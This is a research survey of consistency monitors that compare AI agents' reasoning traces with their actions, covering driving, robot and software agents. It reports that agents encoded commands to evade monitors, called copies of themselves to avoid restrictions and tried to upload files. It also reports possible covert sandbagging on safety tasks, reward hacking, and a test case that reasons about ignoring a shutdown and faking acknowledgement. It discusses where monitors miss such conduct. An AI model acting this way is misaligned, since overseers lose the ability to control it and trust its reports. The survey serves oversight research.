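The largest observations of working agents come from developers who monitor their own staff's use of them. In March 2026 OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor read everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning and tool calls, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. It had found agents encoding commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming, and the most common problem was an excessive drive to complete the task.

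OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks whose use inside the company also revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the incidents and added monitoring of whole runs. OpenAI wants to know whether each action is allowed and also "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" A step-by-step consistency check answers neither question. A long series of actions can match the reasoning at every step and still lead toward an outcome the user would never have approved.

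By September, OpenAI required monitoring of all internal tool-using work with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, this monitoring alerts staff who can stop the work, and OpenAI paused noncompliant workloads until they met its safeguards. The 34 severe flags in 54,218 replayed tasks, mentioned earlier, come from the same period. OpenAI says Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

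If an agent writes that it will encode a command to get past a filter and then does so, a consistency check would miss it, but OpenAI's monitor should flag it because it looks for misbehaviour of any kind. The consistency check would flag RepairAgent's empty patch, which departs from the stated plan, while OpenAI's monitor would miss it because the patch breaks no rule. If most misbehaviour comes from eagerness to finish the task, openly stated misbehaviour may well be more common than departures from the plan that break no rule. An agent that treats a restriction as one more obstacle has no obvious reason to leave its workaround out of the trace.

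A developer with this much data could estimate the recall ceiling for a consistency check by counting how many confirmed cases involved a mismatch between reasoning and action. The estimate would probably be too low, because a monitor that reads traces finds misbehaviour most easily when the trace describes it, and in those cases the action usually matches the reasoning. Harmful actions that follow an innocent plan are harder to find and would be undercounted. The developer could reduce this bias by adding cases found in other ways, such as staff complaints or damage discovered later.

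### When misbehaviour is rare or unseen

Estimating the recall ceiling to within about ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 100 cases of misbehaviour. Collecting that many would take about 150,000 tasks at the rate of severe flags in OpenAI's replay, assuming that every flag was correct. This is feasible for a large developer. The same estimate can't be made for deliberate sabotage, because OpenAI had seen no examples of it by March. Mismatch rates from agents that make accidental mistakes are no substitute, because a model that misbehaves on purpose may have some choice about what to write beforehand.

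Finding no cases limits how common a behaviour can be, but the limit depends on what share of cases the monitor catches. If a perfect monitor found no sabotage in 54,218 independent tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 18,000. If the monitor caught only one case in ten, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,800. If it caught none, the result would put no limit on the rate. An operator can't learn from ordinary use which of these monitors is running, because the record omits the cases the monitor missed. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI corrected it to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

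Sandbagging, or deliberately performing worse than one could, is especially difficult to observe. In September 2026, the news site Transformer reported that OpenAI said it would probably be unable to catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. A model that sandbags can write a sensible plan, carry it out and produce mediocre work. Under Bouzenia and Pradel's scheme, that run would be labeled an ordinary failure with no mismatch, like 18 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs. A reader of the transcript could not tell whether the model was unable to do better or chose not to.

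## Tests on driving and robot models

A person can judge whether a car's planned path would hit something without reading the model's reasoning. Researchers can therefore give driving data harm labels that don't depend on the reasoning trace, which records of software agents usually lack. Yu and colleagues used such labels to measure how many unsafe paths a consistency check could catch and how often it would raise a false alarm.

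### 150 traces and paths from one driving model

Yu and colleagues ran NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. Ten times a second, the model writes a short reasoning trace and plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. They kept 150 pairs of trace and planned path. They chose scenes to cover 40 kinds of road and weather conditions, and favoured runs with driving decisions they hadn't yet collected. Unusual manoeuvres are therefore more common in this set than on an ordinary drive.

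Two of the researchers first judged whether each trace was reliable (accurate, safe and coherent), using the camera images and video but not the path. They judged "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" unreliable in one scene because that vehicle was in the next lane.

Of the 150 traces, 100 passed. Among the 50 that failed, 43 made a claim about the scene that the images didn't support, 7 proposed something unsafe and 6 were incoherent (6 traces failed on two counts). Traces about routine driving did best. The researchers judged 61 of 75 lane-keeping traces reliable, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 10 about accelerating to overtake. So the trace is least dependable in manoeuvres that bring the vehicle close to other traffic, where a check on the vehicle's actions would be most valuable.

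Among the 100 reliable pairs, the annotators found 26 mismatches and nine unsafe paths. A path that only slows down when the plan in the trace is to stop fully counts as a mismatch, as does one that stays in its lane when the plan is to change lanes.

### From words and coordinates to a verdict

A reasoning trace is written in words, such as "merge right", while a path is a list of positions. Yu and colleagues built three monitors that compare the two in different ways.

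The simplest method is label matching. One program uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to turn the trace into standard labels such as "accelerate" or "steer left". A second program assigns labels from the same list to the path, based on its speed, acceleration and curvature. The monitor reports agreement only if every manoeuvre in the trace appears among the path's labels in the same order. The method reconstructs one that NVIDIA used as a training reward in *Alpamayo-R1*, so training may already have removed many of the mismatches that such rules can detect. *DriveMA* (2026) reports that a similar reward raised agreement from 88.5% to 98.8% in another driving model.

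The next monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, which can handle unfamiliar wording. The judge receives the trace and the vehicle's position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration at 0.8-second intervals along the path. It scores their agreement from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. Positions are relative to the vehicle's initial heading, so the judge has to guess how much of any sideways movement comes from the shape of the road.

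The lane-aware monitor gives the judge the same information and adds the vehicle's position relative to its lane. It takes the possible routes ahead from a detailed map and measures e(j,k), the sideways distance between point k on the path and the centre of route j. It then picks the route with the smallest value of

Σₖ e(j,k)²

and reports the offsets from that route to the judge. In the terms of control engineering, the shape of the road plays the part of the unknown true speed. Measuring from the lane's centre removes most of it from the comparison, leaving the manoeuvre.

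One of the 150 traces shows why this matters. It reads "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." The planned path ends 6.58 metres to the right of the vehicle's initial heading, which looks like the opposite of a left nudge. But the lane itself bends right. The vehicle starts 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre and ends 0.54 metres left of it, so within the lane it moves

0.54 − (−0.96) = 1.50 metres to the left

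The road accounts for the other movement, roughly 8 metres to the right. A judge running on Claude Opus 5.5 scored this pair as a mismatch when given the raw positions, but accepted it, as the annotators had, when given the lane offsets.

Choosing the route that the path follows best may hide wrong turns. If the plan in the trace is to go straight but the path turns right, the best-fitting route will also turn right, and the offsets will look like ordinary lane keeping. The judge also receives the change of heading for both path and route, which should reveal a wrong turn, but only if the judge takes it into account.

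Manalu and colleagues measured direction without reference to the lane, and found that Alpamayo 1.5 went the stated way in only 71 of 155 scenes. Bends in the road also help to explain this result, but they may not explain every failure. The "left" and "right" paths ended only 0.01 metres apart at the median, and bends in both directions would make a real difference harder to detect without removing it. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) used keywords and simple rules about motion to test the earlier Alpamayo-R1, and found average agreement of 48.3%. Both studies included unreliable traces, so neither contradicts the 26% that Yu and colleagues found by hand among reliable ones.

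### Accuracy at finding mismatches

Yu and colleagues tested four judges. Qwen3.5-4B is small enough to run on one graphics processor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a large open model, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a leading commercial model. Jev 1.14 returns only a probability for each possible score. The table shows how many of the 26 mismatches each monitor found and how many of the 74 matching pairs it wrongly flagged, using the median of three runs for each judge. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high.

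| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | Matching pairs flagged (of 74) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | None | 9 | 13 | 41% | 35% | 0.38 |
| Raw positions | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 44% | 85% | 0.58 |
| Raw positions | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 54% | 73% | 0.62 |
| Raw positions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 55% | 69% | 0.61 |
| Raw positions | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 43% | 81% | 0.56 |
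| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 59% | 88% | 0.71 |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 75% | 81% | 0.78 |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 84% | 81% | 0.82 |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 51% | 88% | 0.65 |

Label matching had a slightly lower F1 than raising an alarm on every pair, which would give an F1 of 0.41, with 26% precision and 100% recall.

Lane offsets helped every judge and mattered more than the judge's general ability. The small Qwen model with lane offsets beat Opus 5.5 without them. Most of the gain came from fewer false positives. Across the four judges, the offsets corrected false positives on 21 different pairs. In 16 of these pairs, the sideways movement measured from the lane differed by at least a metre from that measured from the initial heading.

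Some of the remaining errors come from judging too literally. Qwen rejected a "stop" because the nearly stationary vehicle was still moving forward at a few centimetres per second. Others come from missing information. In one scene, the stated plan was to keep distance from a slow vehicle ahead, and speed along the path rose slightly, from 9.26 to 10.21 metres per second. Qwen scored this as a mismatch, although the annotators considered it consistent and safe. The evidence didn't include the other vehicle's distance or speed, so a better judge might not have helped.

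An operator can trade recall for precision. If only a score of 1 raises an alarm, the lane-aware monitor's precision is between 77% and 88%, but it finds only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. That might suit an emergency stop, where a false alarm is harmful. Requiring two flags in a row has a similar effect. In a test with Qwen on 92 of the pairs, it reduced wrongly flagged pairs from 16 to 2 and mismatches found from 22 to 15. In principle, this delays an alarm by only a tenth of a second, because the model replans so often.

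### Time to reach a verdict

Most of the judges take far longer than a tenth of a second per query. Yu and colleagues timed every judge except Opus 5.5, which they used through a service that doesn't report query times.

| Monitor | Median time | 95th percentile | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 0.002 s | 0.003 s | 0.38 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 0.10 s | 0.16 s | 0.65 |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 12.3 s | 0.78 |
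| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 45.6 s | 0.71 |

At 10 metres per second, a vehicle travels about 38 metres before DeepSeek typically returns a verdict, and in the slowest cases the 6.4-second plan is already over. Most of the delay comes from the text these judges generate before they answer. Jev avoids this step and is nearly fast enough to check every plan, but almost half of its alarms are false. The times also exclude preparing the lane offsets. The most accurate judge has no published timing, so nobody has yet shown that a monitor can be both this accurate and fast enough for driving.

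A slow judge may still be useful. Consecutive plans overlap heavily, so a monitor could check only some of them and still catch a persistent mismatch. It would miss a brief one, which can matter if it occurs just as the vehicle swerves. A slow judge is less of a problem for software agents, since most of them can wait a few seconds before deleting a file.

### How many unsafe paths the check catches

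Among the 100 reliable pairs, seven of the nine unsafe paths were mismatches (78%), compared with 19 of the 91 safe ones (21%). Nine cases is a small sample, so Yu and colleagues also searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes for unsafe paths that followed reliable traces. They kept 15 as a challenge set, and ten of those were mismatches (67%).

The next table compares alarms with the safety labels. The top row shows a perfect check, based on the annotators' labels. The last two monitors ignore the trace. SelfOracle raises an alarm when the camera images look unlike those it was trained on. The headway monitor raises one when another road user is in the area the vehicle could reach within two seconds.

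| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Precision | Challenge set flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 7 | 19 | 27% | 10 |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 28% | 7 |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 25% | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 18% | 8 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 16% | 10 |
| Label matching | 2 | 20 | 9% | 4 |
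| SelfOracle (better of two versions) | 3 | 16 | 16% | 1 |
| Two-second headway | 4 | 33 | 11% | 4 |

In the main set, all four judges caught every unsafe path that a consistency check could catch. They also did better than the monitors that ignore the trace, but those monitors are simple, and the simulator doesn't provide some of the data that stronger safety monitors need. On the challenge set, lane offsets gave no clear benefit. Judges with only raw positions flagged seven to nine of the 15 cases, about as many as judges with lane offsets.

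The precision formula from control engineering gives the 27% in the top row when the base rate p is 9/100, the recall ceiling d is 7/9, and the share b of safe paths with mismatches is 19/91.

Nine unsafe paths in 100 would be a terrible rate for a vehicle on a public road. Suppose instead that one path in 10,000 is unsafe and that d and b stay the same. Then

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)b) = 0.000078 / (0.000078 + 0.20877) = 0.00037

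or about one real case in 2,700 alarms. At ten plans a second, there would be an unsafe path roughly every 17 minutes, and about two alarms every second. For half of the alarms to be real, b would have to fall to about 1 in 13,000.

Ordinary driving probably has a lower b than this collection, since it contains more lane keeping and fewer unusual manoeuvres. But even if b were ten times lower, only about one in 270 alarms would be a real case. Requiring two flags in a row wouldn't solve the problem either. It removes the judge's errors, but most of the false alarms here are true mismatches that happen to be harmless, and a perfect judge would flag those too.

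A mismatch still multiplies the odds that a path is unsafe by d/b, or about 3.7, and agreement reduces them to about 28% of what they were. A vehicle couldn't brake hard at every alarm, but it could use this information to decide which plans to check more slowly and thoroughly, or which recordings an engineer should review first.

### How far to trust these rates

With nine unsafe paths, changing one label would move the recall ceiling from 78% to 67% or 89%. The challenge set alone is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 42% to 85%. Pooling the two sets gives 17 mismatches among 24 unsafe paths, or 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 85%. That interval treats hand-picked cases as a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. It seems fairly safe to conclude that mismatches are common among this model's unsafe paths, and that a substantial minority of those paths match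 their traces.

The labels are another source of error. Two annotators practised on 20 pairs together, then one of them labelled nearly all the rest. The second independently labelled ten, and the two agreed on consistency and safety in all ten. That result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. Reasonable people evidently disagree about whether a path "materially departs" from a sentence, since on the harder challenge set the two annotators initially agreed on 13 of 19 reliability labels and 14 of 18 consistency labels. They then settled their differences and dropped four pairs.

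Leaving out the unreliable traces probably matters most. The full collection of 150 pairs contains 17 unsafe paths, so eight of them followed traces that the researchers had excluded. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of those eight were mismatches. A perfect check running on every pair would have caught 7 of the 17 unsafe paths (41%) if all eight matched their traces, and 15 (88%) if none did. The true figure could well be near the low end, because a vehicle whose reasoning is wrong about the road can still act exactly as that reasoning describes.

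A working monitor would also need to screen out unreliable traces automatically, since no annotator can check them during driving. The monitor in *When Reasoning Helps Action* suggests that partial screening is possible. Using the camera images and the trace, it flagged 86% of the Alpamayo 1.5 traces that a Claude judge rated incorrect and 10% of those the judge rated correct. At those rates, screening the 150 pairs would reduce the unreliable share from 33% to about 7% of the traces that pass. With the 71% detection rate found using a different judge, the share would fall to about 14%. Foutter and colleagues build the screening into the check itself. A trace passes only if its description fits the scene, the description supports the justification, the justification supports the decision, and the path fits both the decision and the justification.

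Yu and colleagues tested recorded pairs of reasoning and action from a single model. They never let an alarm affect the driving, so their results can't show whether acting on a mismatch would prevent a collision.

### Choosing an action that fits the plan

The comparison can also be used to pick a better action before anything goes wrong. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do What You Say* with a simulated robot arm that tidies objects on tables and in kitchens. The arm's model writes a list of steps and the next one to carry out, such as "pick up the soup", then produces movements until it is ready to reason again. On tasks like those in its training, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. In one case, the arm picked up the cream cheese instead of the soup.

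At each step of the plan, the system generates ten candidate sequences of movements and runs each in its own copy of the simulator. As each finishes, GPT-4o compares the resulting images with the written step and answers whether the step has been achieved. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. These are the average success rates for the model with the most training data:

| Tasks | Without selection | With selection |
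|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in a different way | 81% | 91% |
| Different surrounding objects | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

Sampling more candidates doesn't by itself explain the gain on new combinations. A rival method also sampled ten candidates but chose among them using a learned score that ignored the written plan, and it succeeded on only 16% of those tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the rival scored short fragments of movement rather than whole steps and started from a model that wrote no plans.

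Selection can only work if at least one candidate is good. It raised success from 30% to 82% when the task was to put cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket, but only from 2% to 4% with milk and tomato sauce. For the model with the least training data, selection lowered success on new combinations from 18% to 16%. Selection also doesn't protect against a bad plan, since it would choose the movements that best carry out that plan.

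The biggest limitation is that the system predicts each candidate's outcome by running it in a copy of the same simulated world in which the robot is being tested, so the prediction is essentially perfect. Once GPT-4o accepts a candidate, the system sets every copy to that candidate's final state and continues from there. In effect, the robot gets up to ten tries at each step and keeps one that worked. A real robot would have to rely on imperfect predictions and couldn't undo a mistake such as dropping a bowl.

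Speed is also a problem. Wu and colleagues report an average of 347 milliseconds per movement step with ten candidates, compared with 147 for one. That average is low because each query to GPT-4o, which takes seven to ten seconds, covers many movement steps. A real robot would pause noticeably at each new part of its plan. Newer judges are probably faster, and a purpose-built checker can be much faster. *Pre-VLA* (2026) describes one that takes about 184 milliseconds per candidate, though it scores movements against the instruction and the scene rather than a written plan.

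### Later work on prediction and correction

Research in 2026 confirmed that selection depends heavily on the quality of the prediction and of the judge. *Verify2Act* (2026) tested a related method on a real robot that rearranges blocks. A learned world model predicts the outcome of each proposed plan, and a critic accepts the plan if that outcome meets the goal. With its own world model, every plan the robot executed was correct, while other methods executed a wrong plan in 5% to 7% of trials. With a weaker world model, the robot executed 38% of plans without approval because it had run out of attempts. These plans succeeded slightly more often (67%) than the approved ones (59%), so approval based on poor predictions did not identify better plans. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a follow-up to *Do What You Say* that shares two of its authors, warns that a judge's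 overconfidence can make the choice of action worse and proposes a method that takes the judge's uncertainty into account.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* corrects the reasoning instead of choosing between actions. When its monitor predicts that a trace will turn out wrong, it steers the model towards different words as the model writes the trace. On the 300 driving clips where Alpamayo 1.5 had strayed furthest from the human driver's route, this cut collisions from 46 clips (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%). Choosing the best of four complete traces left collisions on the same clips at 15.3%, so the improvement is unlikely to come entirely from picking clips on which the model had done badly, where almost any second attempt would look better. Over all 888 clips, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The method also took more than two seconds per plan.

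The same correction didn't help a robot arm controlled by a model called DeepThinkVLA. The model's statements about what to do next went from 69% to 86% correct, but the arm's success rate stayed at about 78%. Before correction, when the model's trace included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the other way 14.9% of the time, and didn't move detectably in the remaining 76.1%. Some of the motionless cases are surely harmless, since the model may state that it will grasp an object while the arm is still reaching for it. Even so, a simple check of gripper movement against stated intention would raise alarms almost constantly on this model. Improving the text can't help much when the movements don't follow it, but selecting among actions might, because it tests the outcome directly.

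When the movements do follow the text, a plausible trace can still lead to a bad path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) points out that even a correct trace can mislead the planner. Its method computes the path's direction with and without the trace and adjusts how much the trace changes that direction, so the vehicle can rely on its reasoning less when following it would make the path worse. A consistency check might count the safer path as a mismatch.

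## Tests of consistency checks on text-based agents

A software agent's action is usually a short command or a tap on a screen, so a monitor can compare it with the reasoning trace without the lane offsets that driving monitors need. It is harder to find out which actions were harmful, because most tests record only whether an action or answer was correct and lack the harm labels that Yu and colleagues had for driving. These tests measure honest mistakes, so a developer has to work out separately what the results imply about misbehaviour.

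### Three designs

In the simplest design, a judge sees the trace and the action together and decides whether they agree. The judge can use every detail of both, but seeing the action may influence how it interprets the trace. If the plan in the trace is to "clean up the project" and the command deletes an old branch of the code, the judge can easily decide that the plan included the deletion.

A second design hides the action. A model reads the trace and predicts what the agent will do, and software compares the prediction with what the agent does. This is the closest of the three to a residual in control engineering. If the predicting model supplies probabilities, the residual can even be a number, such as

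r = −ln P(action | trace, recent history, current state)

An action the model gave a 60% probability has a residual of 0.5, and one it gave 1% has a residual of 4.6. A vague trace spreads the probability over many actions, so it no longer passes the check easily. But a good trace can also omit details. For example, "Search for the function" doesn't specify the search terms, so this design suits agents with few possible actions.

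The third design does not use the trace. A model infers the agent's goal from its actions and compares that goal with the user's request, which makes this design a request monitor. A developer could instead compare the inferred goal with the agent's stated plan, which might reveal gradual drift that isn't visible in any single step.

| Design | What the monitor receives | What it produces | Model calls per check |
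|---|---|---|---|
| Joint judge | Trace and action, usually with the request | A verdict, often with a reason | 1 |
| Prediction | Trace, history and current state, but not the action | A predicted action for software to compare | 1 |
| Goal inference | Actions and their results, then the request | An inferred goal, then a verdict | 2 or 3 |

*AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that takes less compute. It turns the agent's current intent and its action into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and measures how far apart they are. Its thresholds are strictest for destructive actions, and it averages recent scores so that one exploratory step doesn't raise an alarm. A language model then confirms the high-risk cases. One of the system's two checkpoints comes after a tool has run, so it can correct the agent's next decision but can't prevent a deletion the tool has already made.

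The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes no model calls. One rule stops the agent at its second tool error, and another stops it if the final answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. The rules detect only these conditions. When the researchers corrupted 374 tool calls so that they still ran normally, the error rule fired in 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.5% for the same tasks without corruption.

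### Inferring the goal from the actions

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) introduced an early version of goal inference called InferAct. It runs only when the agent attempts an action from a list of critical ones, such as clicking "Buy Now". A language model reads the actions and results so far and describes the task the agent seems to be doing. A second call checks whether completing that task would also fulfil the user's request. If not, and the agent may still be partway through, a third call checks whether the agent is on the right track.

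The test accepts a purchase that is more specific than the request, such as a grey vanity bench with metal legs when the user asked for a vanity bench, but not one that lacks details the user specified. In one shopping task, the agent chose custom-sized blackout shades for a user who needed them to be 66 by 66 inches. InferAct detected the mismatch, while the other detectors in the comparison missed it.

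InferAct had the best balanced accuracy in eight of nine combinations of task and judge, but its alarms on the shopping tasks were not very informative. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the published figures imply a precision of 71%. The agent failed 70% of those tasks, so an alarm at every purchase would have been right nearly as often. The same judge also raised false alarms by adding requirements that were not in the task. For example, it flagged an agent that had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, on the grounds that the apple might have needed slicing first.

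The alarms did help direct limited human attention. Fang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play the user, with access to the right answers, and let it review at most half of the tasks. When the alarms determined which tasks it reviewed, three rounds of written feedback raised the agent's success rate at shopping from 30% to 48%. The rate reached 37% when a plain judge chose the tasks, and 57% when the simulated user reviewed everything.

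These experiments concern unintentional mistakes by an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo. More recent request monitors can check every proposed action instead of only critical ones, as *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* describes. But InferAct's blind spot is still relevant. It misses harm that the user requested, because the agent's inferred goal matches the request.

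### Predicting what a phone agent will do

In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction design on agents that operate a phone by tapping, scrolling and typing. At each step the agent looks at a screenshot, writes its reasoning and acts. A separate evaluator then receives the reasoning, the screenshot and any history the agent uses, and outputs the single action the reasoning most plausibly implies. It needs the screenshot because it can't turn "click the confirm button" into a specific action without knowing where the button is.

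The datasets also contain the right action for each step. Comparing it with the action the reasoning implies and the action the agent takes separates two kinds of error. In an execution error, the reasoning implies the right action but the agent takes a different one. A reasoning error occurs when the agent takes the right action although its reasoning implies another. A monitor in ordinary use has no list of right actions, so it could report only that the implied and actual actions differ.

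Dong and colleagues tested six agents on three datasets. In 14 of the 18 combinations, the reasoning was right more often than the action. The table shows four of the combinations. Its last column gives the share of wrong actions that followed right reasoning, and so must have been mismatches.

| Agent and dataset | Wrong actions | Execution errors | Reasoning errors | Wrong actions that must be mismatches |
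|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, AITZ | 23.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 15% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, CAGUI | 8.8% | 2.3% | 8.1% | 26% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidControl | 23.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 23% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, CAGUI | 39.0% | 21.8% | 2.9% | 56% |

These four include the lowest and highest values in the last column, 15% and 56%. That column gives a minimum for the recall ceiling. The true ceiling is higher if some wrong actions followed reasoning that implied a different wrong action, but the published results don't separate those cases from the ones where reasoning and action shared a mistake. The share of good actions that involve a mismatch, b, ranges from 3% to 16% in these figures, well above the rates of a few percent or less that Bouzenia and Pradel found in coding agents.

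Some of this difference probably comes from the evaluator. It agreed with human labels in 77% to 94% of cases, depending on the agent and dataset, excluding about a fifth of the sample where the annotators disagreed or couldn't decide. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B on AITZ, the evaluator misread about 23% of the traces, while execution and reasoning errors together made up 13% of steps, so misreadings alone could account for all of those errors. AgentCPM-GUI-8B was also the evaluator, which makes it more likely that the agent and the evaluator share the same weaknesses.

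In one published example, strict matching created a mismatch. An agent looking for podcasts in a news app wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, but it correctly pressed the phone's own back key instead. The study counts this as a reasoning error, although the agent did more or less what it had said. A practical monitor would need to treat such actions as equivalent, for instance by comparing the screens they lead to.

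It is also unclear whether larger models make fewer execution errors. Dong and colleagues report that the error rate falls steadily as models grow but still exceeds 10% of steps at 72 billion parameters. In their results table, however, two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model have error rates of about 9% on the same dataset.

### Judging reasoning and answer together

Santano built a joint judge that scans finished transcripts of safety tests. It receives the question, the reasoning and the answer, and returns a verdict, a confidence level and a short justification. It checks whether the answer follows from the reasoning, not whether the answer is correct. The judge goes through six kinds of inconsistency in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits.

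| Kind | What is wrong | Share identified in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't engage with the question | 80% |
| Contradictory reasoning | It argues in incompatible directions | 0% |
| Apparent confusion | It is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | The answer goes against the conclusion | 75% |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points raised | 62% |
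| Perfunctory reasoning | It is too thin to have produced the answer | 83% |

Only reversal and abandonment are mismatches in the sense of a consistency check. The other four are defects in the trace itself.

The benchmark has 60 transcripts. Most of the inconsistent ones were made by editing either the reasoning or the answer in a real transcript. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the scanner had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, precision was 73% and recall was 63%. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, recall was only 39%, and the model often failed to produce output in the required format. Santano used this benchmark to choose the judge and repeatedly revise the scanner, so accuracy on new transcripts is probably lower. Edited transcripts also tend to resemble slips, which are the easier kind of mismatch to find.

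In one edited example, a warehouse robot decides how to respond to a shutdown signal. It concludes in its reasoning that it should ignore the signal and perhaps send a false acknowledgement. Santano replaced the answer with one that accepts the shutdown, which changed the correct label to "inconsistent". A monitor that flags this example would be right about the mismatch, but the answer is safer than the reasoning.

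Santano then scanned real transcripts from three models. On open-ended questions about moral uncertainty, the scanner flagged about 1% of transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% from gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about which stage of training or use a text came from, it flagged 26% from Gemini, 15% from DeepSeek and 7% from gpt-oss-120b. No model was the most consistent on every kind of task, so an operator can't apply a false-alarm rate from one kind to another.

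Most flags were for perfunctory or absent reasoning, not for answers that contradicted the reasoning. Some of these flags probably reflect how the companies provide the traces. Gemini returns only a summary of its reasoning, which can look thin or leave out the step that led to the answer. In one transcript, Gemini's summary ended leaning towards "evaluation" as the source of a text, but its answer was "pretraining". The scanner labelled this, with high confidence, as a reversal, but the full trace might have shifted to "pretraining" before the answer. Santano had to drop GPT-5.4 because the default settings exposed no reasoning.

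Other flags are debatable. Gpt-oss-120b considered whether to recommend faster drilling that might kill alien organisms. It noted that it could offer some general guidance, but decided on "a brief refusal" and gave one. The scanner flagged the missing guidance. False alarms like this matter because the benchmark gives little information about how common they are. The scanner flagged none of the 15 plainly consistent transcripts, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 18%. All but the highest of the rates that Santano reports for real transcripts are below 18%.

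The transcripts come from safety tests, but nobody labelled which answers were misbehaviour, so the results don't show how much misbehaviour the scanner would catch. The one test with simulated harmful actions, such as blackmail, had only a single transcript per model, and the scanner flagged none of those transcripts.

### Predicting misbehaviour from the trace

OpenAI's suite of monitorability evaluations includes misbehaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the suite's datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). A model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The monitor may see only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. A grader then checks the monitor's answer.

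The suite has three kinds of question. The first is whether a change to the prompt, such as an added hint, influenced the answer. The second is which steps the model took to solve a problem with few possible solutions. The third is about a property of the outcome, such as whether a coding agent cheated on its tests. Only some tests of the third kind deal directly with misbehaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) uses one that doesn't, in which the model has to answer a question about a missing chart. The monitor reads the reasoning but not the answer, and predicts whether the model will say that it can't see the chart.

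The main score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

g-mean² = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases passed

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and passes 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't measure precision. If 1 run in 1,000 involved cheating, fewer than 1% of the first monitor's alarms would be correct.

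Tests that use hints need an adjustment, because a model may have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% of runs with it. The hint then explains at least (50 − 20)/50, or 60%, of the hinted answers in runs with the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a related score, which takes the share of these hinted answers that the monitor flags, divides it by that 60%, and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flagged 45% of them would score 0.75.

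Random variation can make a useless hint look effective. Guan and colleagues therefore split the 30 runs with the hint and the 30 without it, using 60% of each to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. This corrected an earlier result in which monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run. That result came from a test for deliberate underperformance, but by that stage of training there was too little of it to measure.

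### Reasoning, actions or both

In the September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. It again did substantially better when it saw the reasoning, or everything, than when it saw only the actions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had found the same for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

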